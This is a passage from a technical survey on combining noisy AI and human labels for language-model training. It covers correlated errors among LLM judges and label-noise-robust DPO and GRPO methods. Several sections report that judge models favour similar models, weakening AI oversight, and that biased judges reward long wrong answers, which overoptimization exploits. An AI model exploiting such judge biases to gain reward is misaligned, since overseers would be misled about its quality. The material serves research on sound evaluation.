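Developers train a model instead of using the votes directly because labelling functions abstain on many items. A model that reads the whole text can pick up other cues and handle items that no function covers. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the model's error falls with the number of unlabelled items at the same rate as it would fall with the number of hand-labelled items in ordinary training. One condition is that, once the votes are known, an item's features give no further information about its true label. Systematic error violates this condition. For example,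 if every function tends to accept bad long answers, an answer's length gives information about its true label that the votes don't.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built these steps into a working system, *Snorkel*. Weighting the functions' votes by their estimated accuracies improved the final models' performance by an average of 5.81% over unweighted votes. On four public datasets, the models came within an average of 3.60% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel than by hand labelling, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than that of models trained on seven hours of hand labelling.

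Snorkel estimates the accuracy of its labelling functions without gold labels, but its users still keep a small hand-labelled set for developing the functions and another for the final test. Snorkel also tries to learn which functions tend to err together, whereas the 2016 method relied on users to declare such links. That is reasonable when a user has written a dozen rules and knows that two of them search for the same phrase, but it is much harder when the labellers are language models.

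### What a shared error does to the estimates

Suppose two labellers are each 80% accurate but always give the same answer, and a third is independent of them and 70% accurate. Each of the first two agrees with the third 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The value of 2*g* − 1 is therefore 1 for the first two labellers as a pair and 0.24 for each of the other two pairs. The formula gives *m*₁ = *m*₂ = √(1 × 0.24 / 0.24) = 1 and *m*₃ = √(0.24 × 0.24 / 1) = 0.24. The estimated accuracies are therefore 100% for each of the first two labellers and 62% for the third.

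Because of this mistake, the soft labels follow the identical pair with complete certainty, so a fifth of the training set is wrong but labelled with 100% confidence. A majority vote would be no more accurate, because the pair always outvotes the third labeller, but at least it would not attach a probability to its labels. More unlabelled items would not help, because three independent labellers with accuracies of 100%, 100% and 62% would produce exactly the same agreement rates.

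### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42% compared with 13%. Random picking understates how often even unrelated test-takers would agree, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

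The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate and sharing a base architecture about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

A measure of shared error has to allow for accuracy, because two good models will agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one called CAPA:

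$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}$$

Here *c*_obs is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one from its stated probabilities, averaged over questions. *p̄_j* is the average probability that model *j* puts on the correct option, and *n* is the number of options, assumed to be the same for every question. *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with these accuracies. For two models at 80% on four-option questions, *c*_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is 0.42.

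Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After allowing for each model's true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Choosing a judge from outside the set of models under test therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when only models from different developers were compared. The models in both studies are now old, but the trend was towards more shared error.

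For a panel of judges, the practical question is how many independent opinions it is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this from the average correlation φ̄ between the errors of *k* judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

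The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Replacing the majority vote with Dawid–Skene or accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the real and simulated panels, even when Kohli gave these methods access to the gold labels.

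Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. But in a separate test where judges chose the better of two answers, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones.

### Whether a different model family helps

Developers often choose a checker from a different model family in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same claims, giving 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. The outcome of interest was false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If the two accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

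$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the overlap expected by chance. When p is 20% and ρ is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

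For the family comparison, Gorbett and colleagues took each verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, the second probe's false agreement was 8.4% both within and across families, while the first probe's figures did not change. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

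The probes did better than the models' written answers, for a similar reason. After the researchers adjusted both to accept claims equally often, false agreement was 9.1% for the first type of probe and 13.3% for the written answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also ran Dawid–Skene on the models' verdicts to estimate each model's error rate. Two models cannot both accept more false claims than the better one accepts alone, so the lower of their estimated error rates should be an upper limit on how often both accept a false claim. On film reviews, when the verdicts came from written answers, the true rate exceeded that limit in 51 of 78 pairs. The models' shared mistakes had made them look more accurate than they were, as with the two identical labellers.

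Some shared errors are detectable without gold labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 72 is less than 61, both are wrong about the same claim. Counting such contradictions gives a lower bound on how often the models agree on a wrong answer. This bound can be far below the true rate, because two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

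### Correcting errors with three or more labellers

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken Dawid and Skene's assumption. They require labellers' errors to be independent only among items with the same true label and the same observable features, such as the length, language or difficulty of a text.

Under that assumption, three or more labellers are enough to estimate each one's sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* for items with given features. The method then replaces each vote *X* (1 for yes, 0 for no) with a corrected value:

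$$M = \frac{X - f}{s - f}$$

The denominator is Youden's J for that kind of item. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, a yes becomes 1.14 and a no becomes −0.29. The corrected votes average exactly 1 over truly positive items and 0 over truly negative ones, although neither value makes sense as a label for a single item. Errors in the estimated rates would shift these averages, so Egami and Shin combine three corrected votes as *M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃, in which small errors in the rates largely cancel.

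They tested the method on regressions that use the labels as data and measured its coverage, which is how often a confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. In simulations where the independence assumption held by design, coverage with three labellers was 94.8%, compared with 1.8% when the majority vote was treated as the truth.

A harder test used real data, 1,412 online complaints in China. The regression related whether a complaint accused prefecture officials of wrongdoing to whether it was reported upwards, and three language models labelled the accusations. Coverage was 15 to 57% when any one model's labels were treated as correct, 86% with the new method, and 98% with a correction that used 500 gold labels. The new method therefore recovered most of the lost coverage without any gold labels, but its intervals were still too narrow or off-centre.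 Two of the three labellers were versions of GPT-4, which may have reduced the method's coverage.

The independence assumption is hard to check. With three yes/no labellers, the model has seven unknowns for each kind of item, and the pattern of votes supplies only seven numbers, which leaves none to test the assumption. A fourth labeller leaves six numbers for testing, and researchers can also check whether different sets of three labellers give the same result. But passing these checks doesn't prove independence, and Egami and Shin recommend collecting some gold labels when it is in serious doubt.

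### Why comparisons alone cannot reveal a judge's bias

Many developers have only one judge and a large set of pairwise comparisons. A natural idea is to add the suspected bias to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate it along with quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this cannot work for a fixed feature of an answer, such as its length. Their model is

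$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where θ is an answer's true quality, *x* is 1 for a wordy answer and 0 for a terse one, *c* is the judge's preference for wordiness and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding any amount δ to the quality of every wordy answer, and subtracting δ from *c*, leaves every probability unchanged.

For example, suppose the judge prefers a wordy answer to a terse one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. This could happen if the wordy answer has quality 1.0, the terse one has quality 1.5, and the judge adds 1.0 for wordiness. It could also happen if the wordy answer has quality 2.0, the terse one still has 1.5, and the judge has no bias. The terse answer is better in the first case and worse in the second, but both cases predict the same verdicts in every comparison. The position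 bias κ, however, can be estimated from the data, because the same answer can appear first in one comparison and second in another.

Software will still return an estimate of *c*, because it usually starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are likely. Here the prior treats any part of apparent quality that correlates with wordiness as bias. This worked well when Xu and colleagues gave judges sets of 30 answers with known quality, some padded with authoritative-sounding filler. The corrected ranking from Llama-3.1-8B found 82% of the five best answers, up from 50%. But on real summaries, where people tended to prefer the longer ones, the same correction lowered the figure from 52% to 43%.

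Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the raw ranking does. With ten trusted comparisons per set, the check accepted no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but it accepted only 34% of the useful ones. With 40, it accepted 59% of the useful ones. The trusted comparisons can come from people or from a stronger judge, but if they come from a stronger judge, the check will miss any bias the two judges share.

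The other solution is to write each answer twice, once tersely and once at length, and have the judge compare the two versions. Because both versions have the same quality, the judge's choice reflects only its preference for wordiness and the position effect. Forty answers written both ways were enough to estimate *c* without a prior, whereas 26 times as many ordinary comparisons had added no information about it. The design assumes that the extra words add nothing of value, which is easy to ensure with filler but much harder with a detailed explanation.

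### Why the two results do not conflict

Egami and Shin correct labels without gold labels, whereas Xu and colleagues prove that a bias cannot be found without gold labels or a special design. They make different assumptions about errors. Egami and Shin allow all the labellers to be biased towards long answers, provided they err independently on those answers. Suppose three judges each accept 40% of bad long answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept only 6.4% of those answers, and their disagreements on others help to reveal the error rates. If they err on the same answers, all three accept the same 40%, and the method will count those answers as good.

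In Xu and colleagues' model, the bias adds the same amount to an answer's score every time the judge scores it, so there are no independent errors to compare. A second judge of the same kind would not supply them. If its preference for wordy answers were weaker, the data would show the difference between the two judges' preferences but not the size of either, because adding a constant δ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtracting δ from both preferences would fit the data equally well.

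Evidence that language models share errors makes it risky to assume that their errors are independent, even after adjusting for features such as length. Egami and Shin suggest treating closely related models as a single labeller, varying the prompts, and including people who label without seeing the models' answers. Even if these people are less accurate than the models, they are likely to make different mistakes.

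## What wrong labels do to training and how human labels correct them

Combining labellers removes some mistakes, but mistakes that the labellers share stay in the training set. The effect of these mistakes on the trained model depends mainly on whether they are random or systematic.

### Random errors weaken a preference, systematic errors can reverse it

Suppose careful people would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 between the two scores. Suppose also that a labeller reverses 20% of all comparisons at random. A wins a recorded comparison if people prefer A and the labeller doesn't reverse the result (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%), or if people prefer B and the labeller does reverse it (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%). A therefore wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to enough of them still ranks A above B,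 but with a gap of 1.05, less than half the correct one.

Strong preferences shrink the most. A 60% preference becomes 56%, and its gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. A unanimous preference becomes 80%, which caps every learned gap at 1.39. A reward model trained on such labels has trouble distinguishing a clear win from an overwhelming one. Developers can offset some of this by lowering the KL penalty β, since the policy depends on the gap divided by β, but no single β restores gaps that have shrunk by different proportions.

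Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a long one 70% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.85, and a judge makes a systematic error by adding a bonus of 1.5 to the longer answer. The judge's gap is then −0.65, and it picks the concise answer only 34% of the time. If a labeller had instead flipped 20% of the human choices at random, the concise answer would still win 62% of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, most of the randomly flipped labels would favor the concise answer about 99% of the time, while most of the judge's labels would favor the long one more than 99% of the time. More comparisons make both results more certain.

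Many real errors fit neither case exactly. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates labellers who flip close comparisons more often than clear ones, and describes this noise model as more realistic than uniform flips. Such errors weaken some preferences more than others without favoring one kind of answer. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preference data contain noise that more data will not remove, because people are subjective, inconsistent and change their minds. If raters disagree because they want different things, extra labels measure the split more precisely but don't determine whose preference the model should follow.

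Estimates of how common wrong labels are vary widely. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise of 20 to 40% in preference data, from both human and AI labellers, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real noise between 5 and 20%. Part of the difference may come from how noise is defined. When people prefer an answer 70% of the time, 30% of the labels go against the majority even if nobody has made a mistake. *ROPO* also cites a study in which a 10% increase in noise lowered the win rate of DPO by 30%.

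### Corrections for a known flip rate

If developers know that labellers flip a share ε of comparisons at random, they can build this into the loss. Write ℓ(*y_c*, *y_r*) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label favors *y_c* over *y_r*. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_c,y_r) + \varepsilon\,\ell(y_r,y_c)$$

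The ordinary loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the policy's preference for the chosen answer grows, even when the label is wrong. The conservative loss is lowest when the policy prefers the chosen answer with probability 1 − ε, so no single label can push that probability to 1. But flipped labels have already moved the preference in the data toward 50%, and the conservative loss moves it further. In the first example, the preference in the data is 74%, and conservative DPO learns 64%.

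Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss and rescale the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_c,y_r) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

To see why this works, suppose the true label favors A. The recorded label favors A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. Averaging the robust loss over these two cases cancels the terms containing the loss for B and multiplies the loss for A by ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average therefore equals the loss on the true label.

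The preference rate that robust DPO learns depends on the flip rate developers assume. If the preference rate in the data is *q* and the assumed flip rate is *e*, robust DPO learns (*q* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). The table applies this formula to a true preference of 90% and a real flip rate of 20%.

| Loss | Assumed flip rate | Learned preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | 74% | 1.05 |
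| Conservative DPO | 20% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Robust DPO | 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| Robust DPO | 30% | no finite solution | grows without limit |

Assuming too low a flip rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, while assuming too high a rate exaggerates the preference. Once the assumed rate exceeds the share of labels that favor B (26% here), the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. But if the validation labels contain the same flips and developers score them with the ordinary loss, an assumed rate of zero scores best.

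Noisy labels weaken the guarantee for robust DPO even when it uses the correct flip rate, ε. For a simplified class of policies, the bound on how far robust DPO falls short of the best policy is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons. Matching the bound for clean labels takes 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, robust DPO performed better under noisy labels than either ordinary or conservative DPO.

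Assuming a single flip rate for all labels cannot correct a systematic error and may make it worse. For the judge with the length bonus, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% would lower the learned preference for the concise answer from 34% to about 24%, further from the true 70%.

### Looking for individual flipped labels

Some methods estimate which comparisons are wrong. One, called FA-DPO, predicts each comparison's chance of being flipped from its features, so in principle it can handle a length bias, but only if the prediction model has the right form. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the policy currently gives the labelled choice a probability *p*, their model of the recorded label is

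$$P(\text{label as recorded}) = w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

Training uses a label as given when its weight is 1, ignores it when the weight is ½, and reverses it when the weight is 0. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights. A penalty keeps each weight at exactly 1 unless the policy strongly contradicts the label.

The accuracy of any such method has a hard limit. Luo and colleagues consider a detector that knows the true score gap *d* and sees one label, which is equally likely to be flipped or not. Its best guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|*d*|), which is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 30% for a gap of 0.85. Identifying every flip in a set of *n* comparisons takes gaps of more than about ln *n*. For 10,000 comparisons, the gaps must exceed 9.2, which means that people prefer one of the answers 99.99% of the time, and few preferences are that lopsided.

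The method can be useful without finding every flip. When Luo and colleagues used it to fine-tune a language model with 10 to 30% of the labels flipped, the model's win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and the model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The second result suggests either that the unflipped labels had errors too or that the weighting helps for other reasons.

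In a simplified linear model, their guarantees also cover flips that depend on an answer's features, if the first fit already points in roughly the right direction. This condition matters because reversing every label and replacing every *w* with 1 − *w* leaves the objective unchanged. If a judge's bias is strong enough to reverse the first fit's direction, the method will treat the correct labels as mistakes.

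### How many weak labels equal one gold label

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, put a value on weak labels in terms of gold ones. If the errors are independent, *n_w* weak labels and *n_g* gold labels together are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n_g + \lambda\, n_w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{I(Y;\tilde Y)}{H(Y)}$$

gold labels. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the true label before anyone has seen the weak one, and *I*(*Y*; *Ỹ*) is the amount by which the weak label reduces it. For a yes/no question with both answers equally common and a flip rate of 20%, λ is 0.28, so about 3.6 weak labels equal one gold label. At 40% it takes about 34. As the flip rate nears 50%, λ falls in proportion to (1 − 2ε)², the same factor that sets the cost of robust DPO.

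Under this formula, more weak labels always help. Systematic errors add a second term to the model's error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\alpha}{(n_g+\lambda n_w)^{\beta}} + \frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n_g)^{\rho}} + \text{irreducible error}$$

Here δ is the weak labeller's bias, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Both kinds of label reduce the first term, which comes from having too little data, but only gold labels reduce the second, which comes from the bias. Weak labels therefore help until a model trained on the gold labels alone is as accurate as the weak labeller, and do harm after that.

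The experiments used medical images, not language-model answers, and the weak labeller was BiomedCLIP, an image-and-text model. One task was to spot cancer in patches of lymph-node tissue. The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Gold labels | Gold only | With 50,000 weak labels |
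|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

The weak labels stopped helping at about 100 gold labels, though this point was between 20 and 50 for photographs of skin lesions and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. When weak labels dominated, using a larger model did not help. Six student models, from 8 to 89 million parameters, all levelled off at an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865.

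The error rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a set of labels is. BiomedCLIP mislabeled 27.2% of the tissue images. Xu, James and Ryu also trained models on labels flipped at random at the same rate, and these models reached 0.938 to 0.958. So 50,000 randomly flipped labels were worth between 1,000 and 5,000 gold labels (the formula for λ predicts about 7,800), while 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels were worth fewer than 100.

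On the X-rays, by contrast, random flips did more damage than BiomedCLIP's own errors. Most conditions in the X-ray data are rare. If 1 patient in 100 has a condition and a labeller randomly flips 28% of labels, only about 1 positive label in 40 is correct. BiomedCLIP's errors at least preserved the difference between normal and abnormal scans. The same arithmetic would apply to rare failures of a language model, such as harmful answers from a model that is nearly always safe.

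The exchange rate is only a rough guide. Fitting the formula to the skin-lesion results gave λ values of 1.46 for one student model and 3.84 for another, which would make a weak label worth more than a gold one, and the formula rules that out. Training also gave every label equal weight, so the 50,000 weak labels had ten times the total weight of the 5,000 gold ones. Weighting the gold labels more heavily might have reduced the harm.

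Xu, James and Ryu draw a simpler practical rule from this, under which developers train a model on the gold labels alone and compare it with the weak labeller on the same 10 to 50 validation labels. They add the weak labels only if the weak labeller does better. The rule correctly predicted whether weak labels would help in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 in which the effect was statistically significant.

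### Judges that are sometimes wrong in reinforcement learning

When rewards are 0 or 1, an imperfect judge rewards a correct answer with probability equal to its sensitivity, and a wrong one with probability 1 − specificity. If *r* is the true reward, the average noisy reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (1-\text{specificity}) + J\,r$$

where *J* is Youden's J. The judge from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, gives an average of 0.2 for wrong answers and 0.9 for correct ones. The constant 0.2 makes no difference, because training compares answers to the same prompt with each other. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7 but keeps its sign as long as *J* is positive.

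Hard problems lose more of the training signal than this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. When half the answers are correct, the average scaled rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by 2.0 with a perfect judge and 1.41 with the noisy one, a loss of 30%. When only 5% are correct, the difference is 4.6 with a perfect judge and 1.65 with the noisy one, a loss of 64%. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect judge gives no signal, but the noisy one accepts at least one of them 83% of the time, and training reinforces it. These updates average out over many prompts if the errors are random.

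Label errors don't average out if they depend on the answer. If the judge accepts 10% of bad short answers and 40% of bad long ones, as in the earlier example of distribution shift, a policy that can't solve a problem gets four times as much reward on average for a long wrong answer as for a short one. Heavy optimization makes such errors worse, which is called overoptimization.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

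When developers check answers against a key, a wrong entry causes the same error every time its prompt comes up, even if the mistakes are random across prompts.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inactive and active wrong labels. A wrong label is inactive if the model never produces the labeled answer. Every attempt then earns 0, and because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, the model learns nothing from the prompt. A wrong label is active if the model sometimes produces the labeled answer, because training then rewards that answer and penalizes the correct one.

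They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with different shares of wrong labels. For the active kind, they replaced the correct answer during training with a wrong answer the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8 before this training.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
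| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive wrong labels, only 80 problems gave any useful signal, but the model still made more than half of the gain it made at 10%. With 90% active wrong labels, it ended up worse than before training. On three benchmarks outside maths, active wrong labels did more harm than inactive ones at every level, and the average score with active ones fell from 56.8 at 10% to 46.7 at 70%.

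Yang and colleagues also found that wrong labels can be corrected during training. Early on, the model improved about as fast on wrongly labelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, because what it learned from the correct labels carried over. Their method waits several passes through the data, then replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and its share of the attempts is rising. With 50% wrong labels, this raised the average from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong labels were active and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were inactive. More than 90% of the replacement answers were correct. With 90% active wrong labels, the average reached only 25.1, about the same as the untrained model. Their theory assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label, and that wrong labels are not too common, which explains why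 the method can fail.

Keeping only the examples with a low training loss is a standard remedy for wrong labels in image classification, but it lowered the score to 18.1 with active labels. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all attempts at a problem earned the same reward, so the method kept the problems the model could learn least from.

### Why Qwen and Llama models differ

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* on several Qwen2.5 models and on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using maths problems, science problems and graph puzzles. They first removed problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts. For the noise experiments, they took between 0 and 90% of the problems and replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer.

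With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Wrong labels seem to have done less harm here than in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, whose model already did worse with 10% active labels. One likely reason is that Rahman and colleagues chose each wrong answer in advance, so the model could stop producing it, whereas Yang and colleagues kept choosing wrong answers that the model was currently giving.

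The same split appeared when data were scarce. Trained on eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points of accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark before its training reward levelled off at 302 steps. Llama 3.2 3B gained 10.8 points before its reward levelled off at 55 steps. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model was memorizing answers. Its training reward in maths rose almost equally fast regardless of how many labels were wrong.

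Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the problem. But according to an AI judge, Llama's reasoning often did not support its correct answers, and this happened more often than with Qwen. To test whether earlier training explained this, the researchers took the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, trained it further on 52 billion tokens of maths text, and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. This model improved in all three settings: with eight problems, with 70% wrong labels and with no labels. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning mostly failed.

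So the difference comes from what the models had learned before reinforcement learning, not from anything fixed in either family. But the experiment can't show that more faithful reasoning was the cause, because the extra training also taught the model a lot of maths.

### Rewards the model gives itself

Some methods use no external labels. Majority voting rewards the model's most common answer, and self-certainty gives a higher reward when the model's predictions are more confident. Both strengthen the model's existing tendencies. If the most common answer is wrong, majority voting marks it as correct, and each round of training makes it more common.

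In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting helped only the maths-specialized Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science at first but collapsed after about 500 steps, as it converged on a single self-consistent output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Yang and colleagues got similar results with Qwen3-4B-Base, where majority voting reached 36.9 on the maths benchmarks and self-certainty reached 20.6, below the untrained model's score. Training on an answer key with half its entries actively wrong gave 35.5, no better than majority voting, which uses no answer key.

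A few trusted labels can make these methods much more useful. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answers for a small labelled set and rewards such as majority voting for the other problems. One component keeps an unlabelled problem only if its rewards develop reliably over training, and another compares the model's internal representations of its answers with those from verified problems. On standard reasoning benchmarks, some configurations using only 10% of the labels beat models trained with all of them.

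Rahman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shao and colleagues in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes raised Qwen models' scores as much as correct ones did, though the effect often failed to carry over to other model families. A random reward has a *J* of 0, so any gain must come from abilities the model already had and that training brought out. A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that its training labels were good. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the rise depends on the labels.

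### Subtracting the judge's error

None of these corrections reliably removes a judge's systematic bias, because the labels alone don't reveal it. With some human labels, developers can measure the bias and subtract it. Xia and colleagues do this in debiased DPO. They start with *N* comparisons that only an AI judge has labelled and *n* that people have labelled, and have the judge label the second set too. If *ẑ* is the judge's choice and *z* the human one, the loss is

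$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI only}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the AI labels. The second subtracts an estimate of how much the judge's errors distort that loss. In the earlier example, the judge picks the concise answer 34% of the time and people pick it 70% of the time. The comparisons with both labels show this 36-point difference, and adding it back raises the learned preference to 70%. Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction to estimate averages.

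The weights *w* are there because the two sets of answers may come from different models:

$$w(y_1,y_2\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Here π_AI is the model that wrote the answers in the AI-labelled set, and π_Hum is the model that wrote those in the human-labelled set. If π_AI is twice as likely as π_Hum to write each answer in a pair, the pair gets a weight of four. When these probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate the ratio.

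The method makes several assumptions. Prompts in both sets must come from the same distribution, human choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy must be flexible enough to represent them. The human-labelled set must also include every kind of answer found in the AI-labelled one, because no weight can make up for missing comparisons. Under further technical conditions, the shortfall from the best policy has three parts, proportional to

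$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert$$

where *v* measures the policy's complexity, ν is the rate at which judge and people disagree, and the last factor is the error in the estimated weights. The bias itself doesn't appear, but a judge that disagrees with people often needs more human labels to correct.

The noise in the debiased estimate can cancel the benefit of having AI labels. Suppose people have labelled 100 comparisons of the concise and long answers. Used alone, these labels estimate the 70% preference with a standard error of 4.6 points. If the judge's choices are unrelated to the human ones within this group, the debiased estimate has a standard error of about 6.6 points, because it contains the noise of both sets of choices. AI labels make the estimate more precise only if the judge tends to agree with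 people on individual comparisons. Even when AI labels don't improve precision, they may help by exposing the policy to a wider range of answers.

### Results with simulated and real human labels

Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on three tasks. They gave each judge an artificial bias towards the first answer, the longer answer, or answers typical of its own writing. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63 to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the comparisons had target labels.

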